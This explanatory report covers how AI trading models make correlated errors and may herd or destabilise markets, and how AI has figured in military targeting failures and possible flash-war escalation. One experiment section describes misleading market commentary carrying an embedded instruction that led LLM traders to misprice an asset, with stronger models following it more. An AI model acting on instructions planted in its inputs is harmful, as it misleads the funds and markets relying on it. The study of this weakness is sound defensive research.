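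Another variation is more worrying for a market in which many firms use the same model. The researchers labelled good tips red and bad tips green, the reverse of the usual colours, and explained the labels clearly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still got every decision wrong, selling on good news and buying on bad, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. A hundred funds using the older model would have made the same mistake together without copying anyone, so it would not have counted as herding in the narrow sense. All four models are now well out of date, and the Claude 3.7 result suggests that newer ones may avoid this error, though they could share others that nobody has thought to test for.

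### Do language models produce bubbles?

People in laboratory markets often push an asset's price far above its value, even when they have enough information to calculate that value. For example, if a share pays an average of $0.70 a year forever and cash earns 5% a year, the share is worth about 0.70 ÷ 0.05 = $14 to someone who doesn't mind the risk. People may still pay $25 because they expect to sell it for $30.

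In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), Thomas Henning and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with language models. Some markets contained copies of one model, and others mixed several. The models mostly traded near the calculated value and produced much smaller bubbles than people do. Hansen and Lee point out that the models had full information about expected dividends and interest rates. The experiment therefore tested whether they could price an asset when given the necessary figures, whereas real investors have to guess the dividends.

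Henning and colleagues also found that the models' strategies varied less than people's. This did little harm while the models valued the asset correctly. If the dividend figures had been wrong, such similar strategies would have offered little protection against the error.

Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025) did see bubbles in a simulated stock market. He gave language models different roles, such as buying shares that looked cheap or following price trends, and the models generally kept to them. Prices often moved towards the shares' value, but they could also overshoot it or respond too slowly. This is compatible with Henning and colleagues' results, because a model told to follow trends will buy a rising share even if it could work out that the share is overpriced. Lopez-Lira warned that if firms gave their models similar instructions, the models could trade alike and destabilise the market.

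### Why adding more traders may not cancel their errors

When traders make unrelated mistakes, one buys too much while another buys too little, and much of the error cancels out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied what happens when the mistakes are related. They split each trader's order into a part that responds to the gap between price and value, and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average remainder among *N* traders is

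$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second does not depend on *N*, so it sets a floor.

To measure the correlation, the researchers gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, recent price moves, volatility and analysts' views. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and the floor was 0.010, so ρ was a little under 0.5. With eight models, the formula gives a variance of about 0.011 for the average remainder, compared with 0.003 if the models were independent. Even an unlimited number of models would reduce the typical size of the average remainder by only about 30%.

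Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. This is the main evidence for the paper's title, but the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six pairs, and the statistical tests probably overstate how certain the pattern is. The remainder can also reflect sensible behaviour rather than error. If two models both trade less when volatility is high, that adds to the correlation, and more capable models may be better at noticing the same relevant facts.

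There is separate evidence that models make the same mistakes. Ross and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, chance would produce a match about 33% of the time. Another study they cite found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

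### What happens as AI traders take over a simulated market

Ross and colleagues then built a market for a single asset whose value started at $100, rose to $120 after about a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two-thirds. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the rest were noise traders who bought and sold at random. The language models received recent prices, their own holdings and an imperfect estimate of the asset's value. The researchers ran the market with three different models and varied the share of AI traders from none to all.

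Prices tracked value better as the share of AI traders rose. When every trader was an AI, the average gap between price and value was $1.33 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. This ranking matched how heavily each model traded in response to a gap. But the AI traders replaced traders who ignored value, so almost any program that used the estimate of value would have brought prices closer to it. The experiment does not show that a market of language models would price shares better than a market of human professionals.

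Traders who all push the price in the right direction can also push it too far. In this market, the price change each round is a constant *d* multiplied by the average net order. If every trader orders *m* units for each dollar of mispricing, a gap of *G* becomes

$$G' = (1 - dm)\,G$$

With *dm* = 0.5, a $20 gap shrinks to $10, then $5. With *dm* = 1.5, the price overshoots by $10, then falls short by $5, but eventually settles. With *dm* = 2.2, it overshoots by $24, then falls short by $29, and the swings keep growing. Each trader buys when the asset is cheap and sells when it is expensive, but they all place their orders before seeing how far the others will move the price.

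The value of *d* is high in a thin market, where few other traders are ready to absorb an order. Gemini ordered about 1.5 units per dollar of mispricing and Sonnet about 1.15. By this formula, Gemini's swings would start to grow once *d* passed about 1.3, and Sonnet's once it passed about 1.7. Gemini, which tracked value best in this experiment, would therefore be the first to become unstable if buyers and sellers withdrew. Ross and colleagues report that AI traders improved prices on average but made the market less stable at its worst moments.

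### When all the traders read the same false news

In another experiment, the researchers showed every AI trader eight pieces of market commentary in each round. When the commentary was mixed and generic, the models still tracked value better than the noise traders, and all their orders pushed the price in the right direction. In other runs, every piece contained the claim that the displayed estimate was 25–30% too high and an instruction to use a lower one.

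Misleading commentary reversed the benefit of adding AI traders. As their share rose, the price moved further from the asset's value, and when all the traders were AIs, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. When the value rose to $120, the commentary implied a value of only about $92 to $96, so a trader who believed it would sell at a price of $100 when it should have bought. Gemini's orders pushed the price in the right direction 68% of the time and Haiku's 54%. Sonnet, the most capable of the three on general tests, managed 42%, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

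The commentary contained an instruction as well as false information, and better models may do worse in this test partly because they follow instructions more reliably. The commentary was also unusually one-sided. In real markets, some people make money by disputing a popular story, and most funds would not let a language model take trading instructions from a news feed. The researchers ran each combination only three times. The experiment is more convincing as a demonstration of how shared information can defeat diversification than as an estimate of the effect's size.

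An opponent could exploit the same weakness. If many funds' models use the same news sites as inputs, a false report could mislead them all, much as fake orders do in spoofing. Whoever planted the report would not need to know how any of the models worked.

### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, is running a market simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. In it, language models act as portfolio managers, deciding how to divide money among investments (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). The central banks plan to compare the models with managers that follow fixed rules. They want to know how the models interpret information and respond to limits over time, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike.

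This comparison could answer a question that the experiment by Ross and colleagues leaves open. Rule-based managers are a more realistic benchmark than random traders, because a fund that adopts a language model will often be replacing a rule-based program that already accounts for value and risk. BIS launched the project in June 2026 and has not yet announced results.

The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that the three institutions are also considering what officials could do about herding, including ways to halt trading across a market.

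### How much trading do firms leave to AI?

Programs already do much of the trading in markets, but most of them follow narrower instructions than an AI agent that chooses its own investments. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, whose "Val" and "Flo" appeared in the previous section, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, by Commons, reports that Hall named herding as a possible future risk.

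The committee later accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected this in an April 2026 letter from Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, published as *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The letter lists the greater use of AI in financial markets as one of four areas that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee is watching. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was using scenarios and simulations to study the risks, including herding.

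The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, published the most detailed figures in an October 2026 survey. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, but that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that answered the full survey. Of these, 80% used AI agents to support human decisions. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy.

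Few of those agents trade. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected to use agents for tasks such as executing trades or starting payments, even counting deployments still at the planning stage. The survey covers only the UK financial firms of various kinds that took part, so it is weak evidence about hedge funds in places such as Connecticut or Singapore, which might also have good reasons to keep their methods secret.

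Breeden says in *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Using AI for research may be low-risk for each firm, but it can still make traders act more alike. If fifty analysts ask the same model whether a bank looks sound and all get the answer that they should sell, they may all approve the same trade. Even though a person approves each trade, the trades then reflect something close to a single opinion.

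In its November 2026 assessment, the Financial Policy Committee judged that AI agents still had a limited role in the functions most important to financial stability. According to Business Quarter, the committee warned that widespread use could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond. The committee said this could happen even if each agent worked as intended. Hansen and Lee cite a similar argument by the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, who expect AI to make crises more intense because it responds to shocks so quickly.

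Hall returned to the subject in *Principals and Agents*, a speech to a quantitative finance workshop on 11 November 2026. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall as saying that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of ready buyers and sellers. Hall was again describing what such agents might do, and the survey published two weeks earlier suggests that few UK firms had given them the freedom to do it.

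### Does AI make traders more alike?

AI could make traders more varied. A small fund can now analyse thousands of company reports, which once required a large staff, so more investors can form their own opinions. Firms also have a strong commercial reason to trade differently from one another, since a trade everyone else has already made is seldom profitable. They can give a model private data or train it for an unusual strategy. Lopez-Lira's agents followed different strategies when told to, and the models in the Federal Reserve study relied more on their private tips than people did.

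But that study gave its traders different tips by design. In a real market, two funds that ask the same model about the same public report may have no private information that would lead them to trade differently. Varying the prompts doesn't always make the trades differ either. Hansen and Lee told models to behave like ordinary people driven by greed and fear, automated advisers, or perfectly rational investors, and the resulting trades were strikingly similar. Lopez-Lira had more success with instructions that specified a strategy. A firm that wants its model to trade differently probably has to change the data or the strategy, not just the model's personality.

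The supply of models is also concentrated. According to Lewis Silkin, the three largest providers accounted for 54% of the model-supplier relationships that firms reported in the UK survey. That figure counts contracts rather than trades, and firms can use one provider's model in very different ways. Still, a faulty update from one provider could affect many firms on the same day.

Using more providers reduces only the errors specific to each provider's models. Suppose 40% of the variance in traders' errors comes from the model family they use, 20% from news that everyone reads, and 40% from causes particular to each trader. If very many traders use one family, averaging their errors leaves 60% of the variance. If they divide evenly among four families with unrelated faults, 30% remains, because the family part falls from 40% to 10%. Adding more families cannot bring the total below the 20%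 that comes from shared news. If the leading models are becoming more alike, as Ross and colleagues found, their faults will be related and the gain will be smaller.

On present evidence, AI seems likely to make prices more accurate when the models have good information and the market is calm, but to make traders' mistakes more alike when the information is bad. Firms can notice the first effect more easily because it appears in their results every day. They compare models on accuracy, and have little reason to pay for a slightly worse model that makes different mistakes, since most of the benefit would go to everyone else in the market.

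Ross and colleagues propose that regulators measure how similarly models behave, in addition to testing each one individually. A regulator could send the same invented news to fifty firms' systems and compare the orders they produce. The firms would have to connect the systems they use for trading, with their own data, instructions and risk limits, because two firms can use the same model to place opposite trades.

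## What has gone wrong when AI chose targets or informed strikes?

Trading firms that rely on the same model can all make the same mistake, and so can an army's target reviewers if they all work from the same faulty record. Armies now use AI at several points before an attack, and in a few weapons it also makes the final choice. The documented failures include cases where a machine acted alone and cases where people acted on information from software.

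### From sensor data to attack

A planned strike begins with satellite pictures, drone video and intercepted messages. Image-recognition models search the pictures for vehicles and launchers, and some analysts now use chatbots to interpret other intelligence. Analysts keep a database of their conclusions about each site, including its location and who uses it. Planners use these records to list proposed targets and match each target to a weapon. Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders review the list before a crew launches a weapon. US forces call this sequence the "kill chain".

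Maven Smart System, software from the US company Palantir, now handles much of the middle of this chain. It is a decision-support system, meaning it recommends targets or actions and a person then approves them. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times.

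An autonomous weapon chooses its own target after launch. With many drones in Ukraine, a pilot instead picks the target on a video screen, and software steers only the last part of the flight, a technique called last-mile guidance.

### The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times investigated the attack and found, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, that people sent the drone to the petrol station and onboard software chose exactly what to hit there. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

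Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which had antennas or emitted radio signals. This alone is weak evidence of AI, because a drone can follow a preset route with the kind of software that aircraft autopilots have used for decades. Investigators also found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer capable of running AI models, which a drone following a preset route would not need. Its contents were not encrypted, so Ukrainian officials could read the terrain pictures that the drone used to navigate and the code that listed the kinds of object it had learned to attack. The list included propane tanks, so investigators inferred that a propane tank was the likely target.

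Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who are not neutral, but outsiders confirmed some of it. Reporters saw the remains of two similar drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed that the computer in their photographs was a Jetson Orin. This supports the account of the hardware but does not show what the software did on 6 July. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that she made this conditional on the findings being right.

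Even if they are right, the software's choice of target probably did not cause the three deaths. The drone hit a wall on its way to the target, which could also happen to a drone with a pilot or with fixed coordinates. Nothing suggests the model mistook people for a propane tank. The people who launched the drone chose a petrol station in a city, and if the attack had worked as planned, burning propane could have killed many more people.

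The operators had given up control at launch, because without a radio link they could not see what the drone was doing or call it off. Gunners cannot recall an artillery shell either, but they choose where it should land. The drone's operators knew only which petrol station it would fly to and what kinds of object it might attack.

People in Zaporizhzhia have since propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. This is similar to the adversarial examples described earlier, but cruder. Even if the sheets work, a drone might still attack something else on its list.

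### Ukrainian drones and a US Navy boat

Ukraine has used autonomous weapons too, probably for longer. In October 2023 New Scientist reported that drones from the Ukrainian company Saker had carried out a small number of attacks with no person involved. According to Tom's Hardware, Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in "autonomous mode" as early as 2024. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until recently, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. Fedorov said the tests killed no civilians, as Digital Trends also reports, but his account is weak evidence because he was a minister describing his own country's weapons.

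The phrase "autonomous mode" can mean that a drone finishes an attack on a target its pilot chose, or that it attacks a target no person chose. Radio jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone shortly before impact. With last-mile guidance, the pilot has already marked a vehicle on the screen, and the drone completes the attack without the link. A drone could also be programmed to look for its own target once the link fails.

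With last-mile guidance, a person still chooses the target but cannot stop the attack once the drone loses its link. If a drone flying at 100 km/h loses its link 300 metres from a truck, the pilot can do nothing for the next 11 seconds, even if the soldiers beside the truck surrender or a civilian car pulls up. The public record supports the conclusion that jamming gives both armies a strong reason to build weapons that nobody can call off. It does not show that Ukrainian drones have killed anyone by mistake because a pilot could not stop an attack.

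Uncrewed vehicles can also injure people without choosing any target. In June 2025, during a US Navy test in California, an uncrewed vessel from BlackSea Technologies suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the captain was rescued and declined medical care. In another test a few weeks later, an uncrewed boat stalled, and a second one ran into it and vaulted over its deck.

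A person familiar with the two accidents told Reuters that software failures and human error had both contributed, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software. If that is right, the cause was more like Knight Capital's than a failure of image recognition, because the problem arose between two pieces of software. The Navy has not published a full technical explanation. A towed vessel should not be able to start its engine, and a physical cut-off would have prevented the capsize whatever the software did.

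### Lavender

Most AI used in targeting provides recommendations to people and does not control a weapon. The best-known example is Lavender, which Israeli forces used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, relying on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known militants to look for signs such as being in a chat group with a militant or frequently changing phones. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people. Early in the war, the army let officers adopt its lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to check that the target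 was a man. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, cites the same report's description of officers as a "rubber stamp" and its figure of up to 10% for the error rate.

The error rate came from a manual check of several hundred of the people Lavender had marked. If it held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them would have had little or no connection to a militant group. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of how many people it killed by mistake. The figure also leaves out much of the harm, because it covers only whether Lavender identified the right person. The officers said that the army often bombed people in their family homes, so a correct identification could still lead to the deaths of a whole family.

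The true error rate also depends on the definition of a militant. One source told Abraham that the training data had included civil defence workers. A model trained on such data would learn to mark other people with similar habits as militants. Reviewers who used the same loose definition would count those markings as correct, so the measured error rate would be too low.

The short reviews seem to result less from carelessness than from the number of targets. Checking 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At one hour each, it would take 18 people working full-time for a year. An army that wanted thousands of targets within weeks could not review them all thoroughly without far more analysts. Checking that a target is a man also catches very few mistakes if most of the people the model wrongly marks are men.

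The Israeli military rejected this account. It told The Guardian that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the conditions of international law. The military and the officers agree that analysts used the system but disagree about what it did and how carefully people checked it. No outside investigator has had the access needed to settle the question.

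If the officers' account is accurate, the main causes were model error and the volume of targets. Automation bias explains less, because these officers said the army knew the error rate and decided to accept it. Warning the officers about automation bias would have achieved little while their orders allowed a 20-second check.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff knew within hours that the missiles were American. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility,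 and President Trump at first blamed Iran.

Bloomberg puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media gives 168 children and 14 adults, 182 people in all, while the UN said in March that around 150 had died, according to Novak (2026), in *All the Times Trump Has Falsely Claimed Something Is AI*. Other reports give totals of up to 175. Bloomberg's figures are minimums, so the Iranian count does not contradict them, and the UN figure dates from soon after the attack. By every count, about 150 or more people died, most of them children, but the exact total remains uncertain.

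The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite pictures show walls separating the two by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. The main US targeting database still listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database.

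The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. But imagery from early 2019 should have shown the walls and play markings, so it may have been somewhat older than reported, or those details may have been hard to see. Either way, recent imagery would have given staff a much better chance of noticing the school.

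Maven's part is harder to establish. The site went into Maven under its old classification, along with other possible targets, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. In past wars, staff took hours to draw up target lists, but Maven cut much of that work to minutes. According to officials who took part in the inquiry, some staff at Central Command, the US headquarters that ran the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing shows its software was to blame.

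Even if Palantir is right that the software worked as designed, Central Command's staff may have relied on it too heavily. If they assumed that Maven would flag an old record, they may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. That would be automation bias if they ignored reasons to doubt the record, but they may simply have misunderstood what the software did. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already found some anomalies.

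The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams, the people most likely to have caught the mistake, by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If each check took half an hour, one specialist would have needed over 60 working days to review 1,000 targets, and ten would have needed just over six. The officials said it was unclear whether a specialist's review would have raised questions about the school.

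A large target list is also more likely to include an error already in the database. Suppose one database entry in 200 describes a building that has since changed its use. A list of 50 targets has about a 22% chance of including at least one such building, while a list of 1,000 will almost certainly include at least one and will include five on average. Maven could therefore have made a disaster more likely, even without introducing new errors, by letting planners prepare so many targets so quickly.

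The available evidence best supports stale data as the cause, made more dangerous by the speed and scale of the campaign. Nobody has produced evidence that an AI model misread a picture of the school. The US made a similar mistake without AI in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had intended to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong, and the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address.

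These explanations do not excuse the people who approved the strike. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and said the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon has not released its own inquiry, so most of what the public knows about Maven's role still comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

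### The false report about a Chinese ship

The false information in Minab came from people, as far as anyone has shown, but in another incident during the same war it came from a chatbot. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote for CNN that a report claiming a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme had circulated across the US military that spring. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air, before officials looked at the report more closely and discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

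An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used the chatbot to interpret intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. This second step probably made the mistake harder to catch, because officers who would have questioned a chatbot's answer received it in a format they were used to trusting.

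News outlets that retold CNN's story differ on who combined the public information and secret intercepts. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says that the analyst gave the chatbot a mixture of the two, while Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* says that the chatbot combined them. If the analyst chose the material, a colleague could have checked the answer against the same few documents, but if the chatbot searched for it, a reviewer would first have had to find out what it had used. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

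The whole account rests on four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. Neither the Pentagon nor the command responded to requests for comment. One source called the report "entirely false", but CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Another said the incident "almost started a war", which is a judgment about how China would have reacted to a boarding.

If the sources are right, this is the clearest case of model error among the incidents in which people acted on AI output. Keating also calls it a textbook example of automation bias, which is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has said what checks were made before the report went out, or whether the analyst knew that the interpretation was wrong. The analyst may have checked the answer badly under time pressure, which is a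 different mistake from seeing no need to check it.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts had always failed to ask where their information came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see the sources. CNN's sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny, and that the US military had no single standard for verifying AI output.

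People stopped this operation in time. Ships move slowly, and preparing to board one leaves enough time to reread a report, whereas the crews of the Patriot batteries in 2003 had about a minute.

### How readily do people defer to a machine?

Investigators can seldom tell after an incident whether people trusted a machine too much or would have made the same mistake without it. Experiments can test this by giving some people a faulty aid and others none. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was usually reliable but failed to mention certain events. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of those events, even though their gauges were accurate, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid wrongly told students to act, most did so despite contrary gauge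 readings.

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries made a military decision. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, and could change their answer after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew more. If soldiers behave similarly, a short introductory course on AI could make overreliance worse.

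In another 2024 study, Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked people to decide whether to fire on targets in a simulated drone mission. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision about 60% of the time in one experiment and about two-thirds of the time in another. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but their final answers were not much better than guesses. The images appeared only briefly, so participants had good reason to be unsure, but they often deferred to the robot without good evidence that it was reliable.

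Most of the people in these experiments were not soldiers, and none of their decisions could kill anyone. Training and real consequences might make a targeting officer more careful, though fatigue and pressure from commanders could have the opposite effect. The experiments show that people can defer to a faulty machine even when they have the information to correct it, but not how often this happens in an operations room. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. Despite their limits, the experiments support that concern.

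### Can AI make targeting more accurate?

People also choose the wrong targets without AI. In August 2021, a US drone crew and its commanders watched a car in Kabul for hours, mistook its driver for a terrorist and killed ten civilians. An Air Force review found that confirmation bias was one of the causes. Software that impartially compared new evidence with the original suspicion might have prompted someone to reconsider.

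Supporters of AI in weapons also argue that unguided bombs and artillery shells cannot react to what is below them, whereas a weapon that recognises objects could turn away from a bus. Some experts cited by Antena 3 think armies should eventually have to fit such systems. Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, a US research organisation, proposed in 2022 that armies use AI to protect civilians, for example by alerting crews when people enter a target area or when a building has changed since the last review. A working alert about changed buildings might have saved the school in Minab.

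There is better evidence that AI helps weapons hit their targets than that it protects civilians. In a 2025 report for CSIS, Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At 15%, almost six drones miss for every hit, while at 75%, one misses for every three hits. Some of the drones that miss may fall on people nobody meant to attack. But a drone can also accurately hit the wrong target, and the estimate does not count civilian deaths.

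AI can also be much worse than people at recognizing targets. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow. Newer models are probably better, but the figures show why an average accuracy can mislead an officer. Someone who learned to trust the system in good weather would need to stop trusting it when it snowed.

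Experts have long observed that automation can reduce total errors while increasing the share that people cause. Suppose a headquarters makes 100 targeting errors a year, 50 of them from human judgment. If AI cuts the total to 20, with 15 from human judgment, the human share rises from 50% to 75%, although people make 35 fewer errors. So a list of incidents in which an officer trusted a machine too much cannot show whether the machine did more harm than good.

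An army could still harm more civilians with a more accurate system if it used the system to strike more often. If one strike in 50 hits the wrong target, 100 strikes will hit two wrong targets. If AI halves the error rate but the army carries out 1,000 strikes, ten will hit the wrong target. To find out whether the gain in accuracy outweighs the increase in strikes, researchers would need to know how many strikes each army carried out with and without AI, and how many civilians each strike killed, adjusted for the kind of target. Neither the US nor Israel has published figures that would allow this comparison.

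## Could AI systems escalate a conflict faster than leaders can stop it?

Each failure in the previous section involved software on one side only. If two rivals both automate their defences, each system reacts to the other, creating a feedback loop. A flash war would be a conflict in which automated systems escalate this way faster than people can intervene. Nobody has seen one, so the concern rests on an argument, a comparison with markets and some simulations.

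### Scharre's argument

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, argues in an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours that armies will automate partly because their rivals do. A commander may distrust a machine's judgment, but staff who need a minute to react will lose to enemy machines that need a second. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, has asked how the US should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions but make them faster.

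An army can test its own software for years and still not know how it will behave against the enemy's, which is secret and can change at any time. EFF, a US digital-rights group, calls such interactions "impossible to model". Once machines are fighting at their own speed, nobody can pause the fighting. Scharre made this point in Foreign Policy (2018), noting that regulators can pause trading in a share but battlefields have no such fail-safe.

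Scharre expects the change to take decades. Since the 1980s, warships have had defences that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, but navies have rarely used them that way in combat. The argument does not depend on an arms race either. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) denies that there is one, but warns that armies that believe they are in a race may test their systems less thoroughly.

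### An exchange that lasts 78 seconds

Suppose a warship is patrolling 60 km from another country's coastal missile battery. Officers watch while the ship and the battery run automatically, following rules that are all meant to be defensive.

| Time | What happens | Response rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | One of the ship's drones drifts off course, and the battery's targeting radar locks on to it | Lock on to any unidentified aircraft within 20 km |
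| 2 s | The ship jams the radar | Jam any radar that locks on to our drones |
| 5 s | The battery fires at the drone | Treat jamming as the start of an attack and fire at the nearest aircraft |
| 8 s | The ship fires at the battery | Fire at any battery that launches a missile near us |
| 11 s | The battery fires at the ship | Fire at any ship that launches a missile at us |
| 75 s | The ship's missile hits the battery | |
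| 78 s | The battery's missile hits the ship | |

The officers first hear an alarm at five seconds, when the battery fires at the drone. The ship's officers then have three seconds to prevent their ship's reply, and the battery's officers have six to prevent the second launch. After that, they can save lives only if they can destroy their own missiles in flight. They have about a minute, but an officer who does this gives up the chance to hit back while the enemy's missile is still coming.

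The two governments find out several minutes later, each from a true report. One hears that a battery shot at a stray drone and then at a ship, while the other hears that a ship jammed a radar and then attacked a battery.

None of these rules needs deep learning, and testing might not have exposed the problem. The ship's engineers may have tested their jamming rule on simulated batteries that held fire when jammed. The battery's engineers may have assumed that a drone would turn away once a radar locked on to it. Nobody has both sets of rules, though anyone who did could find the fault in an afternoon.

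### How far does the comparison with markets hold?

Escalation between military AI systems resembles the 2010 flash crash. In both, programs act faster than people can follow, rivals keep their software secret, and each program reacts to what the others have just done. But a single exchange could pause all E-mini trading, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme share trades. Rival armies have no equivalent body that can pause the fighting, and nobody can undo a missile strike. Bargain hunters also help to stop a fall in prices, but a battle attracts no one who plays a similar role.

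Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton suggest a substitute in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*. Under a treaty, countries would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants and fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If it rose too quickly, every side's automated systems would pause or scale back their attacks, while sensors kept running so that commanders could see what was happening. Brown, Gould and Hamilton accept that an aggressor might benefit. A country could, for example, seize an island in an hour, trigger the pause and use it to dig in. Each side would also have to trust that the enemy's software would stop.

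War is slower than trading in other respects, which makes it safer. A missile at 900 metres a second takes 67 seconds to cover 60 km, and a cruise missile at 250 metres a second takes 40 minutes to cover 600 km. Ships are even slower, so officers had time to catch the false report about the Chinese ship.

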